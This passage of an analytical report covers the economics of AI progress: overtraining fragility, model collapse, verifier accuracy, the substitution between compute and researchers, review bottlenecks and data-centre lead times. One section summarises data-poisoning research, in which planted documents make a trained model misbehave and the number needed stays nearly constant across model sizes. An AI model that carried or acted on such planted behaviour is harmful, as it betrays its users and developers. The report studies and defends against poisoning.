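Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more fragile. Fine-tuning shifts the parameters, and a shift of the same size destroys more of what the model knew if it was pre-trained for longer. They tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of models with 15 to 90 million parameters. Up to a point, more pre-training improved the noisy models, because the underlying model improved faster than its fragility grew. Beyond that point, it made them worse.

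No such decline appeared in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have been trained long enough to show it. Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, got about 1,900 per parameter. But nobody has shown that this ratio determines when the decline begins.

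The main cause may be the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, rather than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pre-training. In SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when the developers began lowering it. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) conclude that the lower rate drives the problem "rather than token budget alone", though they say they can't prove causation.

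The OLMo-1B snapshots came from a single run in which the token count rose as the learning rate fell, so they can't show whether the extra tokens themselves caused the fragility. Springer and colleagues removed this confound in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. Extra text therefore seems to cause some of the damage, at least in very small models.

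Developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning in smaller steps, though the model may then learn the new task less well. They can also mix pre-training text into the fine-tuning data or phase it out gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that both methods reduced the decline. The simplest precaution is to fine-tune several snapshots of the model and compare them before paying for more pre-training.

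### Model collapse

Developers can use models to generate as much text as their compute allows, which could ease the shortage. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models can degrade when each one learns from the output of the one before.

The first model learns from human text and writes a new dataset, which is a finite sample of everything it could have written. Suppose that, on average, one in a million of its documents mentions some rare disease. A sample of a million documents will leave the disease out about 37% of the time. The next model, trained on that sample, is then very unlikely to write about the disease, and the model after that has even less chance of learning about it. Each generation loses more rare material this way. Each also adds its own errors, because no model or training method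 fits its data perfectly. Over many generations the output narrows towards a few common patterns. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the spread of the data shrinks to zero in an idealised case where every generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last.

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then had each generation of the model write a replacement dataset of the same size to train the next. The models still learned part of the task, but they predicted the original articles less and less well. The fifth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about translation into more than 100 languages. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round of training.

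Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that discarding the human text causes collapse. When they kept it and added each generation's output to the training data, the models no longer collapsed. If every added batch is as large as the original dataset, human text makes up only one eleventh of the data after ten batches, but all the rare material is still there.

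That is a good answer to the fear of endless decline, but it doesn't show that the ten added batches were worth having. Training on all eleven takes eleven times the compute of training on the first. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites other research in which even a small proportion of machine-made data hurt performance. The remedy also requires developers to know which text humans wrote, which gets harder as models write more of the web.

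### How good the checker has to be

Developers usually filter machine-made data before training on it, using a checker such as a person, a stronger model or a program that tests code. This kind of verification checks results one training example at a time. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out how accurate the checker has to be.

In the first experiment, a small model learned from 200,000 correct examples to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close only 19% of the time.

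Feng and colleagues then trained new models on this generator's answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times the original number, did worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

For an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data, they derived the highest error rate in the generator that a checker can cope with:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

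φ is the share of correct answers that the checker keeps, and ψ is the share of wrong answers that it lets through. If the generator's error rate is below p*, the new model becomes perfectly accurate. If it is above p*, the model learns the opposite of the truth. The formula amounts to a majority vote, since p* is the error rate at which the kept data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last column below applies it to a generator that is wrong 80% of the time.

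| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Highest tolerable error rate (p*) | Wrong answers in the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no checking) | 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 57% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The change is less abrupt in real tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65. The checker could reach that value while accepting about half of the wrong answers. Because the generator was wrong about 80% of the time, a better checker would have been needed under the two-answer theory. Wrong eigenvalues probably do less damage because they aren't all the same.

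A mediocre checker can also make extra data harmful. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a weak checker gave its best results with about 10,000 examples, and training on more made the model worse.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and used Llama-3, which wrote better ones, to choose among them. Llama-3's choices were no more useful for training than a random selection, while Llama-2's own choices produced a model better than the original. The best checker, which compared each summary with one written by a professional, did better still. Training on the eighth of the machine-made summaries it selected produced a better model than training on the full set of human ones. But that checker needed a human summary of every article, so it can't replace the people who write them. A developer can estimate p* from a small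 sample with known answers, which takes much less compute than training a model to see whether a checker's choices help.

Yi and colleagues proved, for a simple statistical model, that over many rounds of generating, checking and retraining, the results drift towards the checker's best estimate. Suppose the true value is 10 and the checker's best estimate is 9.5. A model that starts at 7 will improve as it moves towards 9.5, but one that starts at 9.8 will get worse. Stricter checking changes how fast the model approaches 9.5, but it still ends up there.

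The experiments followed the same pattern. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of checked retraining until its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000. Without checking, its output deteriorated badly. The theory predicts less benefit for a developer that already has a strong model, because a biased checker has less room to improve that model and can make it worse.

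### Corrupted documents in a growing pile

Errors in machine-made data are mostly accidental, but in data poisoning someone deliberately plants documents so that a model trained on them will misbehave. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that the number of documents this takes is nearly constant across models of very different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Many people had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. The behaviour they planted was simple, and the result may not hold for subtler attacks or for the largest models.

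If the number of planted documents an attack needs is roughly constant, buying more clean data doesn't weaken the attack, and it makes those documents harder to find. Suppose an attack takes 500 documents. A random audit of 100,000 documents would find about five of them in a collection of 10 million, but would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one in a collection of a billion.

Every additional supplier also gives an attacker another way to tamper with the training data. The kind of checker Feng and colleagues studied may not help much, because their theory assumes that the checker accepts or rejects each example independently, while an attacker can write documents specifically to pass it.

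A developer that buys data without checking its origin therefore risks harming its model as well as wasting money. The new batch may duplicate text the developer already has, so training on it amounts to another pass over the same material. It may also contain planted documents or unlabelled machine-made text, and the latter undermines the plan of keeping the human original. Reading a sample can reveal poor quality, but the buyer also needs records of who produced the data and how. Without those records, even heavily discounted data may not be worth buying.

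### What developers spend on data

Developers publish very little about what they spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues say the shares of research and development spending that go to people, data, experiments and running models are among the biggest unknowns in measuring AI progress. The compute totals in Anthropic's accounts don't separate writing and filtering training data from other research.

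Generating and checking data could take a lot of compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the generator is as large as the model in training and the checker accepts one answer in five, each accepted token takes about ten operations per parameter to produce, which is more than training on it takes. Running the checker takes further compute. An outsider who looked only at payments to data suppliers would miss all of this, because it appears as compute.

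Training tasks for reinforcement learning are even harder to value. A developer has to pay for the problem, for the test that scores the answers, and for someone to check that the test doesn't reward the wrong behaviour. The amount of such data is a poor guide to its value. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which 1,000 worked examples of reasoning raised ordinary models to about the level of models trained by reinforcement learning. Even if a developer published how many tokens or tasks it bought, outsiders would still need to know how much each batch improved the model.

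## Experiments, researchers and review inside a laboratory

Final training runs take up only a small part of a developer's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for them and the rest for experiments, meaning training that never directly shaped a public product. Someone has to think of each experiment, write the code, read the result and decide whether to believe it. The return on extra chips therefore depends on how much of that work the laboratory can do.

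### A formula for compute and researchers

Economists often model production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research it looks like this:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. It is different from the elasticity of an output with respect to an input. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

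When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, the laboratory starts with one unit of each input, and only its compute grows:

| Compute | Effort if σ = 0.7 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
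| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000× | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 5.0 | No limit | No limit |

The choice of σ changes the result by less than a factor of two for a tenfold increase in compute, but by a factor of about 60 for a thousandfold increase. Returns diminish in every column. Even with σ at 2, the first nine extra units of compute add an average of 0.37 each, and the next ninety add 0.29 each. The formula cannot produce harmful returns, because extra compute never lowers the total.

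Multiplying both compute and staff by ten multiplies effort by ten, so the shortfall in the table comes entirely from the imbalance between them. That imbalance is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's compute grew at that pace, its compute per employee would rise by 10% to 65% a year.

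A laboratory's budget can be used to estimate roughly how much a small increase in compute adds to research effort, without knowing σ. If the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, 1% more of an input raises effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up all the rest, 10% more compute would add between 6% and 7% to research effort. The figure would be lower at a laboratory that can't hire as fast as it wants, because that laboratory hasn't chosen its mix freely.

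### Opposite answers from the same four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. They estimated wages, headcount, research compute and chip rental prices for 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They then examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

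The estimate of σ based on raw compute was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories responded by using so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as expected when the two inputs are substitutes.

They also tried counting experiments close in size to a laboratory's largest training runs. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, and laboratories kept spending a growing share of their money on them, as a firm does when the inputs are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

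| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu regard these results as qualitatively similar. The estimate of 0.89 is hard to square with that because it falls on the other side of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. So the finding that compute and labour are substitutes depends partly on how chips are priced.

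Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

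The −0.10 estimate is thin evidence for a hard limit, because it mostly reflects how little headcount moved with relative prices at a given scale of training. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments never changes. The regression holds training compute fixed, which fixes research compute too, so only headcount can still vary. Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate if raw compute were the right measure. But given how they constructed research compute, it is hard to see how the estimate could have stayed the same.

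A laboratory could measure how researchers and compute affect its progress much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would be expensive, or running the same experiment with AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

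### The case against a low elasticity

People who expect compute to hold back research often borrow a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. Tom Davidson argued against this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough note and published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. He considered what happens when AI supplies almost unlimited research labour and the number of chips stays fixed. The formula treats labour and compute alike when their weights are equal, so with a σ of 0.7 the ceiling is again about five times the current pace.

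Davidson finds that ceiling implausibly low, because it would mean that trillions of perfect researchers could not speed up progress sixfold. Those researchers could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He also doubts that factory data can support the forecast. The ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two in those studies, but people apply the result to changes of many orders of magnitude. The lower rows of the table above are doubtful for the same reason. Estimates of σ also tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because firms redesign production around whatever has become abundant. Davidson guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the current pace or higher.

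He also argues that full-size experiments are not essential to algorithmic progress. Over the previous decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

This is a good objection to a σ near zero, but a weaker one to moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time and may have hidden the effect. Small experiments can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale, so a laboratory that tested everything at small scale would probably miss some of the gain.

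Some of Davidson's points apply only when chips are scarce. For example, AI researchers may be quicker and cleverer than the people they replace, which could make up for a shortage of chips. This would not help a laboratory with plenty of chips and too few people, unless it could use the chips to run AI researchers. If AI could do all the research work, a laboratory with ten times the compute could have ten times the experiments and ten times the labour, and σ would hardly matter.

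### Five researchers' guesses

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each of their colleagues suddenly had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing as it had in recent years.

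| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Experiments, if none had bugs | Experiments, if run as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | More than fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.15–1.2× |

If compute and labour have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, 900 times the labour with compute held fixed would speed up research 30 times. All five guesses were lower, which implies a σ below 1, meaning that compute and labour are complements. A twofold speed-up corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, and a twentyfold one to about 0.93.

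These numbers deserve little weight. Forethought found the researchers through its interviewers' own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and coding agents. The researchers also disagreed about the mechanism. One thought that bug-free experiments would save 5%, while others thought they could make experiments up to five times as fast. The question was about extra labour, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what extra compute would do. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for chips, which may be the most relevant remark. More compute would have been used there immediately.

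### Why more researchers can add less

So far F has measured research effort rather than progress. In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, better algorithms arrive at this rate:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ sets whether past progress makes the next proportional improvement easier (above 1) or harder (below 1). The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were one half, doubling the effort would speed up progress by 41%. If σ were also 0.7, ten times the compute with the same staff would speed up progress by only 55%.

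Nobody has measured λ separately for AI research. Whitfill and Wu leave this for later work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli can estimate λ only in combination with other parameters.

The simplest reason for a λ below 1 is that researchers try the same things. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and every researcher picks one at random. On average, ten researchers will test between nine and ten different ideas, a hundred will test about 63, and a thousand will test nearly all of them. Going from 100 to 1,000 researchers therefore raises the number of ideas tested by less than 60%. A manager can prevent this duplication by assigning ideas to researchers, but only until every idea has been assigned.

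Hiring another team also doesn't get the result of a second experiment sooner if that experiment can't be designed until the first one is finished. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can finish the thinking in such a project sooner, while 30 copies of that researcher may not. The training run between experiments takes just as long in either case.

As a team grows, its members also create more work for one another. One researcher Forethought interviewed described engineers who all have to review each other's code, so that development "actually slows down the more engineers you add to a project". That would be a harmful return, which neither formula allows for.

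Using AIs as researchers could reduce or increase duplicated work. Another interviewee thought that copies sharing the same parameters might coordinate more easily than people do. But copies of one model probably have similar ideas, so a thousand of them may explore less than a thousand different people would.

Hiring more researchers may also be a poor substitute for hiring better ones. Tadepalli points out that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, a laboratory that has already hired the best researchers cannot make up for the shortage of talent by hiring more people who are less able.

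### Review as a third input

Someone has to review what the researchers and their tools produce. Reviewers read code before it joins the shared codebase, repeat experiments, and work out whether a better score reflects a better model. If only reviewed work counts, usable output is the smaller of the amount produced and the amount reviewers can check.

Suppose a team writes 20 changes a day and its reviewers can check 30. More compute and better coding tools raise production to 50. Usable output rises from 20 to 30, and raising production further would not increase it until the team can check more. The other 20 changes a day join a queue, which reaches 1,000 after 50 working days. Many of the queued changes were written for code that somebody has since altered.

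The team can also clear the queue by skipping the checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why this is tempting. In their model the cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking it depends on people:

cost of checking = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether work is good. It ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture-capital investment. Experienced reviewers judge work faster but are paid more, so each check costs more if pay rises faster with experience than speed does.

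Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. They check the output when the task is valuable enough to justify the cost of checking. As compute gets cheaper, firms can automate more tasks whose output is too expensive to check. They may still use the unchecked output, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the cost of failures.

A laboratory can lose money by checking its work even when the check saves more than it costs overall, as an invented example shows. A software change is worth $100 if it is right, and one change in 20 is wrong. A wrong change does $3,000 of damage, of which the laboratory bears $1,000. A check costs $60 and catches every error.

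| | Gain to the laboratory | Gain to everyone, laboratory included |
|---|---|---|
| Use without checking | $95 − $50 = $45 | $95 − $150 = −$55 |
| Check first | $95 − $60 = $35 | $95 − $60 = $35 |

The laboratory does better by not checking, but each unchecked change costs $55 overall. If extra compute produces more such changes, it does net harm even though the laboratory's own accounts improve.

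Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of reviewers to shrink as well. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine work themselves, so a company that automates junior jobs trains fewer future experts. They warn that if companies use AI to check AI instead, models with the same blind spots will miss each other's mistakes and give false confidence.

Some checks in AI research also need many chips. Interviewees told Forethought that some techniques work only at large scale, so a small test can't settle whether they are worth adopting. A laboratory with many such candidates needs compute to review them as well as to produce them, and extra chips could relieve part of the bottleneck.

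### Where checking is cheap

A great deal of checking needs no human judgement. A program can test new code or time it to see whether it is faster. Software can also check every step of a proof written in a formal language, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can perform, such as a unit test, as part of production. Their bottleneck therefore covers only the checks that a machine can't perform, and the amount of such checking varies a lot between tasks.

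Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. That could produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. For example, if two processes each use half of a laboratory's compute and AI can improve only one of them, the laboratory's compute would go only twice as far even if that process needed none.

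Developers' own reports give some idea of how far this has gone. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, along with an outside survey:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8× |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of the speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4× |
| Anthropic | How often the model made better research decisions than human researchers | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models |
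| OpenAI | Growth in the share of research compute used for in-house coding by models, over six months to July 2026 | 100× |
| METR survey of technical workers | Self-reported productivity gain | 1.4–2× |

Most of these figures measure activity or opinion. The share that grew a hundredfold at OpenAI must have started at 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. The growth shows that the company found this use of chips worth expanding, but not how much research it produced.

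The figure for merged code is the best evidence here against a strict review bottleneck. Engineers merge code after it has passed the company's required review, so review did not hold output at its old level. Reviewers may have become faster, programs may have taken over part of the checking, or engineers may be reading less carefully. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know what share of merged code the company later undid or repaired. If that share stayed flat while the amount of merged code grew eightfold, it would suggest that review had kept up, at least for errors that come to light quickly.

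Tests of AI models fit the idea that they do best where results are easy to score. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

Anthropic has also divided its research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the combined shares, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the automated tasks are the ones that were slowing research.

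### Whether AI's help offsets falling returns

Each improvement in AI can make the next one easier to find, by supplying better research assistants, while the remaining ideas get harder. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the first effect wins. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
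- the number of ECI points gained from a given improvement in algorithmic efficiency

If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more chips or people. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 ECI points. Each ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

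To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start of that period and use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff later reported. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up.

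Even at 9%, each point gained by other means would eventually bring a little over half a point more through AI's help with research. That gain would bring a smaller one in turn, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI's help would therefore more than double the eventual effect of extra training compute, but it wouldn't overcome the diminishing returns. The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, since Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff's estimate is very likely exaggerated and that engineers' tasks are only part of research. It may be too low for the newest models, whose contribution seems to be rising.

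The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If research effort is growing faster than threefold because models now do so much of the coding, the threshold rises.

Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result by a different method, separating the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip does on them. Both must improve fast enough. If AI can do more tasks but each chip does no more work, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The remaining human tasks limit research if chips do more work but AI can't take on new tasks.

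The share of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, with a return of 3.45 where the minimum is 1. Work per chip is barely sufficient, at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about how quickly models become cheaper to run accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so it leaves out any slowdown from a shortage of compute for experiments.

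## Building time, electricity and payment commitments

A developer that signs a contract for new computing capacity may wait two years or more before the chips are installed and connected to power. It may have to pay for the capacity even if it no longer needs it by then.

### From signature to working chips

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips, according to an industry estimate in Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*. At that rate, $1 billion buys about 20 megawatts of capacity, with $700 million spent on chips and $300 million on the site, building and electrical equipment.

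Anthropic's borrowing roughly fits that split. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Another $15.2 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt, pays for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts.

The developer and its suppliers can work on several steps at once, so the slowest one usually sets the date.

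| What someone has to buy or build | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A large power transformer | about 2.5 years |
| One of the largest transformers, which connect power plants to the grid | about 2.8 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

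The transformer figures come from a Wood Mackenzie survey that Global Data Center Hub (2026) cites in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*. The others come from an Epoch AI essay on lead times. Because the waits are long, companies order equipment before they have a customer for it. Chevron, for example, ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed a contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

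Chips also need memory, and AI companies are spending billions to secure it. But Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, warns that they could end up with too many chips and too few working data centres.

Installation takes time as well. Lenders expect to release the money for Anthropic's gigawatt of TPUs in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. The software also has to work with the chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic wrote its own system to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This takes engineers' time, but it lets the company use whichever chips arrive first.

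In late 2026 the slowest step is usually getting electricity to the site. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term, and Bernstein considers only about 35% of planned US projects credible. These figures are low partly because many of the announced projects are speculative. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that at least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026.

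A developer can try to avoid the grid by generating its own power, but RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* points out that this takes many of the same scarce parts.

Money is probably not the immediate limit for the leading AI developers. Anthropic's suppliers and their partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. The companies that build data centres are more financially fragile. Companies building them for the first time account for almost half of the planned US capacity, and borrowing has become more expensive for some of them. A rich AI developer could therefore be left with an unfinished data centre because its builder ran short of money.

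### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. The grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped allowing data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power and postponed its first group study of large new users. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

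The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. A developer could therefore get a permit to build and still be unable to switch anything on.

ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, but the pause may outlast the audit. Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The order may not apply to sites outside ERCOT's region or to those that rely entirely on their own generators.

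ERCOT had reason to doubt the requests in its queue. In August they totaled over 474 gigawatts, about five times the most electricity the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the first study.

Other states may follow Texas. Nine states, which hold 41% of planned US capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. Most of the promises concern projects where construction hasn't started.

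### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI's essay argues that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. It uses the example of OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and whose compute spending had grown 2.2-fold in a year. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at that rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. But the essay estimates that each tenfold increase in the stock adds about a year of lead time, so OpenAI would not reach a trillion dollars of compute until around 2035.

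The essay assumes that investors pay for one expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and only then pay for the next. These waits add up, which is why the delay is five years even though growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases.

A simple reconstruction gives about the same answer. If each expansion multiplies the stock by 2.2, which would take a year on the old trend, each one takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before. The first five take 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years longer than a year, for a total delay of about five years.

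The total delay depends heavily on the added lead time. The essay's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but it also mentions eight months and describes four as plausible. In the same reconstruction, the total delay is about 3.4 years with eight months and about 1.7 years with four. The assumption that investors wait matters just as much. If developers order the next expansion before the last one has paid off, the waits overlap, and even a year per tenfold increase might delay the trillion-dollar stock by only about two years.

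So far, investors have mostly not waited. Lenders arranged much of the money for Anthropic's data centres and TPUs in early 2026, before its revenue surged. Anthropic also spread the work over five sites, which different developers could build at the same time. According to Cleanview's count from satellite images, developers across the United States started building 38 gigawatts of data centres in the latest 12 months it covered, twice as much as in the previous 12 months. Construction starts fell by 28% in the third quarter of 2026, but October was the second-biggest month on record.

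Starting a building is much easier than finishing one. About 58 gigawatts of US capacity were under construction in November, compared with 65 gigawatts in operation. If that construction took two years to finish at a steady rate, capacity would grow by about 45% in the first year. The leading developers can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the capacity and using chips that do more work per watt. The essay is probably right that building times will slow growth, but 2035 looks too late unless lenders become much more cautious.

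### A chip that waits for power

Suppose a developer buys the $700 million of chips in the billion-dollar example. In their first year, the chips could earn $300 million after running costs and building rent. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the same work becomes about 29% cheaper every year. This example assumes that the chips' earnings fall at that rate and that the developer keeps the chips for five years from delivery, the length of Anthropic's leases on its TPUs.

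| Wait for power | Earnings in the rest of the five years | Earnings per dollar spent on chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | $855 million | $1.22 |
| 6 months | $705 million | $1.01 |
| 1 year | $555 million | $0.79 |
| 2 years | $341 million | $0.49 |

A one-year wait uses up 20% of the chips' working life but costs 35% of their earnings, because they earn the most in their first year. Even if the developer could run them for a sixth year, it would recover only $56 million of the $300 million lost. These figures leave out interest, which would make waiting more expensive.

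The wait for power can also reduce the return on extra chips almost to zero, because they would go into storage with the others. Meanwhile, the return on electrical equipment can rise sharply. For example, an electrical transformer that gets the existing chips running six months sooner would bring in up to $150 million.

### Paying for compute whether or not it is used

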